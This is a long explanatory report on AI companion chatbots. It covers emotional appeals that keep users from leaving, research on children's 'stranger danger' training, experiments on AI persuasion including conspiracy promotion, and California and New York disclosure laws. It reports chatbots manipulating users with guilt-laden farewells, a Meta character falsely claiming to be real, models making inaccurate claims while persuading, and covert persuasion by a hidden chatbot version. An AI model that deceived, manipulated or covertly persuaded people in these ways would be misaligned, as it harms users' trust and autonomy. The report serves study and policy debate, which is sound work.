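A user who held the third idea, "it is a product built to keep me here", would have expected these appeals. The idea is also a fair description of some companies' aims. Current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious about companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

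This idea, like the belief that a chatbot follows a script, leads people to consider what the company wants. But a product designed to hold people's attention may still comfort them, and a user who assumes every kind word is a trick could give up something that helps.

Recognising the tactic may not be enough either. People rated all five appeals as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but the "one more thing" hint didn't make them any keener to quit the app, and it kept people there longest. The ratings and the staying times come from different participants, so this doesn't prove that people recognised the hint as manipulative and stayed anyway. Nobody in these experiments was taught the third idea beforehand, and teaching it would be the obvious next test.

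Knowing about these appeals probably would not have helped Bue, who first needed a truthful answer about whether Billie was real. It may be most useful to someone who already knows that a companion is software and is about to say goodbye. The appeals only work on people who wait for a reply, and a user who expects an appeal can close the app without reading it.

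## What "stranger danger" taught children, and what carries over to chatbots

Schools, police forces and governments taught children to protect themselves from people with hidden aims long before AI companions went on sale. "Stranger danger" became the best-known slogan for these lessons, though several child-protection bodies have since dropped it. Psychologists tested such lessons in everyday settings by sending adults to approach unsuspecting children.

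### A rule about a kind of person

British officials spread the message through short films. BFI's *Never Go with Strangers* describes one that warned children aged seven to ten about accepting lifts or presents from strangers. Officials worried that it would distress children and insisted that a responsible adult be present. This kept it off television for years, but many children saw it in school halls in the 1970s. The National Archives holds a gentler cartoon about a boy and his cat, Charley. A man in a park offers to show the boy some puppies, and Charley stops him from going. The boy remembers that "my mum says I shouldn't go off with people I don't know", they tell his mother, and he gets an apple.

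In the United States, fear of strangers took hold after a few terrible cases. LaChance (2020), reviewing a history of the period, starts with Etan Patz, who vanished from a New York street corner in 1979. APM Reports' *Stranger Danger* (2016) adds two more boys: Adam Walsh, who was murdered in Florida at age six, and Johnny Gosch, who disappeared in Iowa at 12. Until then, police could not enter a missing child's details in the FBI's national crime database. The outcry led to the founding of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and missing children's faces appeared on milk cartons. Allen's *Keeping Children Safe*, a 1998 review in the US Justice Department's juvenile justice journal, cites a 1987 poll in which kidnapping was children's biggest worry, feared by 76% of them.

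A five-year-old could repeat the rule against talking to strangers, taking their sweets or going anywhere with them. To follow it, the child also had to work out who was a stranger.

### Most offenders were people the child knew

Allen, who ran NCMEC at the time, quotes a 1994 estimate that people the child knew committed 70% to 90% of sexual abuse. His staff also reviewed 155 of the center's cases in which someone outside the family had abducted a child. The child knew the abductor at least slightly in 89 of the 106 cases where the child came home alive (84%), and in 33 of the 49 where the child died (67%).

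The abduction figures are rougher than they look. Allen's breakdown of abductors in the first group adds up to 79, not 89, which would make the share 75%. His staff also left out 72 cases in which the child died and nobody identified the abductor, and strangers are probably overrepresented among those. "Acquaintance" covered anyone the child saw regularly, including a supermarket cashier. So the true share of strangers in the worst cases may well be higher than a third. But these problems don't affect the estimate for sexual abuse, which is much more common than abduction.

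Allen cites research from 1978, before the panic began, on 148 men and boys who had sexually assaulted young people. Only 29% of the offenders were complete strangers to their victims.

### When a stranger stops being a stranger

Children also had their own ideas of what a stranger was. When an American television programme asked some of them in 1987, one described a man with a beard, a hat and glasses, and another "a punk rocker that drinks beer all day". Others thought a stranger would be mean, ugly or very big. A child who pictures strangers this way has no reason to be wary of a pleasant man in ordinary clothes.

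Allen quotes David Warden, a Scottish psychologist, who told The Times that children feel someone is no longer a stranger once he has told them his name. Ray Wyre, who treated sex offenders, thought ten seconds of chat could be enough. Neither man gave figures, but both knew the field well. If friendly conversation turns a stranger into someone the child knows, an offender can get around the rule just by talking.

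The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children decided that the "stranger danger" slogan did more harm than good. Its national safety director, McBride, wrote in *Child Safety Is More Than a Slogan* (2011) that the center did not support the message, partly because children "do not perceive attractive or friendly people as 'strangers'". McBride also pointed out that children see adults break the rule all the time by talking to strangers. Some lost children stayed silent while rescuers searched nearby, because the rescuers were strangers.

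New Zealand Police had moved away from the "stranger danger" slogan by the late 1980s. Their *Who abuses children?* (2016) calls it "outdated, discredited and potentially dangerous". They argue that the slogan helps abusers whom the child knows, because children conclude that only strangers will hurt them, and that it gives parents a false sense of security. They want children to learn which behaviours to avoid and report, online or offline, whoever the person is.

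NCMEC now suggests similar wording. *Straying Away from "Stranger Danger"* (2023) advises parents to tell children that they should get permission before going anywhere with anyone, and that they should report anyone who wants them to keep a secret, makes them uncomfortable or tries to take them somewhere. Both organisations were still arguing against the slogan until recently, which suggests that a memorable warning can survive long after experts stop believing in it.

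### What children did when someone asked them to come along

In *Teaching Self-Protection to Children Using Television Techniques* (Poche, Yoder and Miltenberger, 1988), adults working with the researchers approached 74 young children near their schools and homes and tried to entice them to leave. Three-quarters of the untrained children immediately agreed to go. A standard safety programme worked for fewer than half of those who took it. Training that combined a videotape with practice in what to do was highly effective.

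The children in the standard programme had presumably learned some version of the rule, but we can't tell from the result how many of those who went along could have recited it. The clearest evidence that children can know a safety rule without following it comes from gun safety. In studies published in 2004, Himle, Gatheridge and their colleagues tested children who had taken an American programme called Eddie Eagle. The children could correctly describe what to do if they found a gun, but didn't do it when they found one in a staged test.

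Reis, Häßler and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge hardly translates to reality*, measured knowledge and behaviour in a randomised trial with 103 German girls, most of them aged 8 to 12, who had mild intellectual disabilities. Some took ten sessions of training to prevent sexual abuse, including role play, and the others took an equally long course on traffic safety. In a staged test, an actor came into a room where a girl was alone, chatted with her and then asked for a favour, such as a kiss. He broke off if she began to comply, and a trusted adult waited outside. Raters who did not know which course each girl had taken scored videos of the test, giving points for refusing, leaving and telling someone.

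Advantage of the trained girls over the others, in points:

| Measure | Maximum score | Straight after training | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, tested with a board game | 25 | 3.77 | 3.15 |
| Saying what they would do in a filmed situation | 10 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| Acting it out with the trainer | 10 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Responding to the actor | 10 | 1.15 | −0.07 |

The trained girls kept most of what they had learned for the board game, so a study that tested only the game would have found a lasting success. Their advantage with the actor was small and doubtful at first, because it was no longer significant when Reis and colleagues left out cases that had departed from the study's procedures. It was gone after three months, partly because the trained girls had slipped back and partly because the others had improved. These girls may have found it unusually hard to apply a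 lesson to a new situation, so the size of the gap between the game and actor results may differ for other children.

### Why knowing the rule was not enough

Tes' *Secrets made to be broken* (1997) describes how psychologists in Glasgow showed children aged six to ten videos and picture stories and asked how they would respond. In one story, a man with a bandaged hand asks a girl to help carry his shopping into the house. Most of the children would have gone with him. The children quickly learned the rules of stranger danger but stopped following them when an adult needed help or gave an order. They also expected a dangerous man to look odd.

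Many safety programmes taught children to tell someone if a secret made them feel bad, but the Glasgow children were more likely to keep such a secret than to tell. Parents work hard to teach children to be polite and obedient, and one lesson about strangers has to compete with those habits.

Kraizer, Witte and Freyer (1989), in *Child Sexual Abuse Prevention Programs*, describe role plays with about 670 American children. An examiner played with a child's hair or pinched their cheek, and many children objected easily. When she then acted hurt and said she would think they didn't like her any more if they wouldn't let her hug them, many of the same children gave in. Children who had already seen books, videos or games about preventing abuse did no better at the start than those who hadn't.

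After a programme built around practising such situations, average scores in the two main groups rose from 4.4 to 8.3 and from 3.4 to 7.7 out of 14. Scores for untrained children of the same age rose only from 4.5 to 5.0. Kraizer ran the organisation behind the programme, so she had an interest in the result. The children also knew that the examiner wanted to see what they could do, so the role play is weaker evidence of how they would behave than an unannounced test, though stronger than a questionnaire.

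### Practice where it will be needed

The most successful programmes have children practise the response and correct them when they get it wrong. This method is usually called "behavioral skills training". A trainer explains what to do, demonstrates it, has the child rehearse it and gives feedback. Galindo, Candeias and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Skills Training in Portuguese Children With School Failure Problems*, mention an earlier study in which 13 preschool children learned to resist abduction this way, one at a time and in natural settings. All 13 still had the skills two weeks and one month later.

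*Measuring Children's Retention of Skills to Resist Stranger Abduction* (Fryer, Kraizer and Miyoski, 1987) reports that, of the children who had resisted a staged stranger's invitation to leave school, all those retested six months later resisted again. A second round of training helped only two of four children who had failed the first time. The groups were small, and Kraizer was again involved.

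Watching a good demonstration is apparently not enough to teach children how to respond to strangers. Miltenberger, Fogel and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of the stranger safety abduction-prevention program and parent-conducted in situ training*, showed six- to eight-year-olds a commercial safety DVD and then tested them without warning. They did no better than children who had not seen it. Both groups improved significantly after their parents trained them in the real setting. Beck (2008), in *The Evaluation of a Commercially-Available Abduction Prevention Program*, tested six children with a knock at the front door and an approach by a stranger in public. When a child failed after watching the video, a parent trained the child, and the tests continued until the child had responded correctly three times in a row.

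The German girls had also rehearsed, but their gains still faded, possibly because they practised in groups with a trainer they knew, who put on a hat to play the offender. The children in Beck's study practised with a parent in the situations where they had failed. The girls' disabilities might also explain the fading, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

Ordinary school lessons do have some value, however. *The effectiveness of victimization prevention instruction* describes a 1992 telephone survey of 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 16. Those who had taken the more comprehensive school programmes knew more, and were more likely to use the recommended strategies when someone threatened or attacked them. The effects were mixed and small, but positive overall.

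The campaign made two mistakes. Its slogan warned children about strangers when they needed to recognise dangerous behaviour, and many programmes assumed that a child who knew the rules was safe. The second mistake has lasted longer. In *Effectiveness of a predator avoidance program for elementary-aged youth*, Smith, LoPilato and Bergeron (2024) used 34 written questions to evaluate an American programme that rightly teaches that dangerous adults are not always strangers. Children scored better after the workshops, but some questions asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I know if someone tells me a tricking lie". A child who ticks "yes" to that may have become more confident without getting better at spotting lies.

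### What parents hear about chatbots

Official advice on AI companions describes the danger in several different ways. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, mostly treats it as dependency. It tells parents to explain that overuse can overstimulate the brain's reward pathways and create a reliance "similar to other problematic dependencies". It also recommends discussing "the differences between artificial and genuine relationships", setting limits on use and watching for triggers such as loneliness and boredom.

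The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* tells parents that developers design companions to "agree with and support users" rather than challenge them. It suggests that parents use the chatbot with their children and teach them that companions have limits as mental health support. It also lists warning signs, including withdrawal from friends, falling grades and a preference for AI over people.

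The contrast between artificial and genuine relationships has the same weakness as "stranger danger" because it only identifies a category. A teenager can accept that a companion is artificial and still feel unable to leave the conversation, as adults did in the goodbye experiments. The advice about dependency is more useful because it describes something that happens to the user. But the claim about reward pathways goes beyond the companion trials, which mostly measured attachment and loneliness.

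Pennsylvania's point about agreement is probably the most useful of these ideas because a child can test it. A girl who has quarrelled with a friend could describe the quarrel to a chatbot from her own side, then start a new conversation and describe it from her friend's. If the chatbot agrees with whichever side she presents, she has seen the problem for herself. The warning signs are less useful to her because they are addressed to parents and most appear only after something has gone wrong.

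Neither guide gives children a short list of things a chatbot might write that should make them stop and tell someone. NCMEC and New Zealand's police eventually settled on that kind of advice for dealing with people.

### What carries over

Warden's remark about names applies even more strongly to chatbots, because conversation is all they do. Big sis Billie had a name, a face and a family role before its user typed anything. In the month-long British experiment, people grew more attached to a friendly model even as they found it less engaging. Children also grow attached to people they meet online. *Rethinking 'stranger danger'* (Collier, 2004) reports research by the sociologist Janis Wolak on online sexual exploitation. In half of the cases, investigators believed that the young victims were in love with the offender or felt close to him. By then, a warning about strangers meant little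 to them, and an "AI" label may mean just as little to a child who has talked to the same character every evening for a month.

A chat partner's requests are a better sign of trouble than its identity. A child can learn to be suspicious of any chat partner that wants a conversation kept secret, suggests meeting, asks for money or begs them not to leave. This rule works whether the chat partner is a program or a person, which a child often cannot tell. It would also have covered much of what Meta's characters did.

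Judging by the safety studies, knowing the list will not be enough. The examiner who threatened to think "you don't like me any more" made much the same appeal as companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and it worked on children who had just shown they could refuse. Children can easily rehearse closing an app in the middle of such an appeal. Pennsylvania's suggestion that parents and children use the chatbot together could provide this practice, because the parent would be present in the real setting, as in Beck's study. But if the parent only talks about boundaries while the child watches, the lesson is closer to the safety DVD.

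Warnings can also backfire. Lost children hid from rescuers because adults had told them to fear strangers. Similarly, a child whose parents have banned chatbots may hide a frightening conversation for fear of punishment. eSafety sensibly advises parents to tell children that they will always help them, even if the children think they have done something wrong.

### What does not carry over

"Stranger danger" lessons were about an individual who chose a victim. A companion app has no such person behind each conversation. The same product talks to a great many children at once, and its pleas may not be part of anyone's plan. Reporting a chatbot to a trusted adult may only get the app deleted from one phone, whereas reporting a man may get him arrested. However, a company can remove a harmful behaviour from every copy of its product, which nobody can do with offenders, so putting most of the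 burden on the child makes less sense.

Chatbots are also part of ordinary life. The survey that Pennsylvania cites found that over 85% of school-aged children had used AI and 73% had used it for personal reasons. A child loses almost nothing by refusing to get into a stranger's car, but refusing to use any chatbot could mean giving up help with homework. Children would also see adults ignoring a rule against using chatbots, just as they saw adults talking to strangers.

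The stranger tests also had a clear right answer, and the researcher knew within minutes whether the child had gone with the stranger. A child who comes to rely on a companion chatbot does so over weeks, with no single moment at which they should have refused. Flattery and constant agreement involve no request, and even adults whom researchers had prompted to look for manipulation often missed them. A list of suspicious requests doesn't protect children from these, and it might even reassure a child that a chatbot that asks for nothing is safe.

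### How to test a warning about chatbots

Neither eSafety nor Pennsylvania cites a test of whether children act on its advice. Researchers could run one modeled on the stranger studies. They could give pupils a homework chatbot for a few weeks and program it to ask each pupil, once, not to tell their parents about a conversation. They could then compare how many told an adult among pupils who had only heard a warning, those who had rehearsed what to do, and those who had done neither.

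Some people will object to deceiving children. The Glasgow psychologists thought staged approaches unethical, so they used videos. Reis and colleagues argued instead that skipping the test can be harmful, because parents and carers may then rely on training that does not work. Their argument seems stronger for chatbots, since a request from a homework chatbot should be much less upsetting than one from an actor in the room. Parents would still have to consent, and the researchers would have to explain everything afterwards. The researchers should also repeat the test with a different request after at least three months, because the German girls had lost their advantage by then.

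## AI against expert persuaders: where persuasive power comes from

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that chatbots change people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of information very quickly. People often imagine that political persuasion by AI relies instead on flattery, emotional tricks and secret profiling. A commentary from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), for example, warns that a chatbot could work out that someone is lonely or angry and exploit that.

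### Champions, canvassers and ordinary people

Until recently, AI did not seem more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published by May 2025 and found almost no difference on average. Several of those studies used GPT-3, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

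Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, then rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final agreement and that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

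The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. The researchers ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to join the study. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

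| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models had an effect of about 13 points. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

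In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

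Debaters train to impress judges, and the researchers suggest that experienced salespeople or negotiators could be more persuasive. Everyone was also talking to a stranger by text, so the results don't show whether AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or someone in the same room.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote an average of 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6.

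When limited to human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached debater, with no remaining advantage in rhetorical skill. This also helps explain why eight hours of coaching did so little, since it couldn't bring people up to the AI's speed of 300 words in a second.

The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

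The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't explain why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

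The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

### Asking for money

The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money away, since moving a slider on a survey costs them nothing. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of its canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

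The explanation is less clear here than for political opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had earlier found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told Claude to concentrate on what a donation would achieve. Participants rated Claude as more informative, more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This experiment had no slowed-down version, so warmth may have contributed. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly donation.

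### Which changes make a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Newer training for GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 points |
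| Selecting the most promising reply, in models with downloadable weights | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made a small version of Llama, which needs far less computing power than the leading models, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants to run a propaganda chatbot may therefore not need access to the best models.

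The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that psychologists have studied in human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction. These were moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which gets people to talk about their experiences.

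Personal information made the model only slightly more persuasive, which is perhaps the most surprising result given how much people worry about it. Some versions of the model had the participant's age, gender, politics and explanation of their views. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalising the political arguments added more than one point. However, a companion app could learn much more from a year of intimate conversations than a short questionnaire contains, and the study didn't test whether a chatbot could exploit that knowledge.

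### More claims and more false ones

Pressing a model for more facts also produced more errors. In the *Science* study, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an automatic checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged about six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

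False claims do not seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, the models made false claims because they had to produce so many facts that they ran short of solid ones and used weaker ones.

Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Someone who checks one or two claims out of 37 could easily pick true ones and conclude that the rest are true too.

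### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If false facts persuade as well as true ones, a chatbot should be able to argue people into false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

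| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard, with permission to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the chatbot was free to lie, it was on average no more persuasive arguing against a theory than for it, though very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. A simple instruction to use only accurate information made much more, partly because the model then often refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it.

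That instruction only partly solved the problem. A chatbot can pick out suggestive true facts and leave out the context that would make them look innocent, so a user who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under that instruction, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by about five points.

In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted the theories when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

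The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came straight away, and participants knew that the first conversation had misled them. Outside a study, someone misled by a chatbot may never get a correction. Costello and colleagues also found that the chatbot's arguments for a theory had little effect on people's willingness to post in support of it, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

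### What people expect, and for whom

The evidence on what people expect is too thin to conclude that the public is watching for the wrong kind of persuasion. Commentaries like Toronto Metropolitan University's show which dangers writers emphasise, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention widespread concern about personalised persuasion, but researchers do not seem to have asked a representative sample what would make a chatbot persuasive. The *Siren Song* interviews come closer, because they show which replies people regard as manipulative. The participant who trusted a suggestion because it looked like objective fact was taking a risk, if facts are a chatbot's main means of persuasion.

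The popular picture is partly right. Emotional appeals kept people talking to companion apps, and a flattering chatbot may win trust that it can use later. But *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effects of classic sales tricks are "far smaller than intuition suggests". In one, the persuader asks for a large favour, accepts a refusal and then asks for a smaller one. More people agree to the second request, but a meta-analysis cited in the post found no significant effect on what they go on to do.

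There is better evidence for the third-person effect, the tendency of people to think others are easier to influence than they are themselves. In Yan, Yang and colleagues' *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), people rated the influence of automated social media accounts on others at 3.1 out of 5 and on themselves at 2.0. Any one participant could have been right, but they can't all be less susceptible than everyone else. After a task in which they tried to spot such accounts, both ratings rose and the gap widened slightly.

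Knowing about AI may make this worse. In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) found a larger gap among people with more AI literacy for AI-written health misinformation. In a Dutch survey described in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 69.2% of people worried about others getting wrong political information from AI, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they worried less about themselves. None of these studies covered chatbots that argue with their users. The third-person effect probably applies to those chatbots too, since it has appeared with many other media.

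Some people are harder to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, while people who trusted AI changed theirs more. But noticing a chatbot's bias may not be enough to resist it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which about half of the people who talked to a politically biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they were swayed just as much as those who didn't. Warning people about bias beforehand seems to help more, judging by *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

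### Would anyone spend ten minutes on this?

All these experiments paid people to have the conversation. In ordinary life, few people would sit through ten minutes of argument about a policy they hadn't asked about. The *Science* study partly addresses this concern, because its participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Still, they had signed up for a study and set aside the time.

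A recent field experiment gives the objection much more support. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them unknowingly used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Their views moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end, another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the covert version would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

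The hidden version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information, since a chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't deliver much.

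Even so, users of the hidden version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a small gain. Velez and colleagues did not train their model to persuade. A company could do so, but a more forceful chatbot would also be easier to notice.

Campaigns could instead persuade people openly, but would have to get them to take part. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up. The effects of one conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer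 detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

For now, the laboratory results probably overstate how far chatbots can shift elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. That share could still include many people, and Luettgau and colleagues found that 9% of British voters had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election.

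The objection is much weaker when the user starts the conversation. Someone deciding which car to buy or whether to accept a medical treatment may happily spend ten minutes asking questions, and wants as many facts as possible. A chatbot with a hidden aim wouldn't need to win the user's attention, and the user would see a long, detailed answer as good service.

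## Laws that make chatbots say they are not human

Lawmakers worried about chatbots have often started by requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. California passed such a rule for AI companions in October 2025, and New York and the European Union have similar ones. The rules are based on the assumption that people are harmed because they don't know, or forget, that they are talking to a machine.

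### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or research, video game bots that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people use it for company as well as for work. Whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots matters because most of the British adults who sought company from AI used them.

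California's SB 243 requires the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to users in the state, to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. A company could argue that a small "AI" label under a character's name is enough to keep a reasonable person from being misled. But reasonable people also tend to believe a direct answer, and Big sis Billie answered that it was real. SB 243 does not require the chatbot to answer truthfully when someone asks.

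The rules are stricter for users the operator knows are under 18. The operator must always tell them that they are talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, had two provisions that are not in the final law. One would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours. The other would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing.

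The duties on self-harm apply whatever the user believes about the chatbot, and they probably help a user in crisis more than the notice does. To run a companion, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

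### The replacement due in 2027

California has already decided to replace SB 243's reminders for minors. According to a later California Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots in 2025 but promised to build on SB 243. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

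SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors and imposes a much longer list of duties from 1 July 2027, according to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The deletion has no delayed date, so it probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws do. If so, for six months California will require only the general notice for people who might be misled, with no special reminder for children.

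By default, the new law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Instead of a three-hour reminder, which would be pointless under such limits, the law requires periodic notices in language suited to a child. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, discouraging breaks, praising a child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is looser than the requirement Lecher describes, which is that operators must alert parents.

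### New York and the European Union

New York's notice rule has been in force since November 2025, and it applies whether or not a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

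New York's rule covers fewer products than California's. It applies only to an "AI companion", defined as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for research or efficiency, so ChatGPT may well be exempt.

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It lists a dozen features that companions may not use with minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions. The law also treats the "non-sentient nature" of these systems as a settled fact, which many researchers would not. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that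 several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

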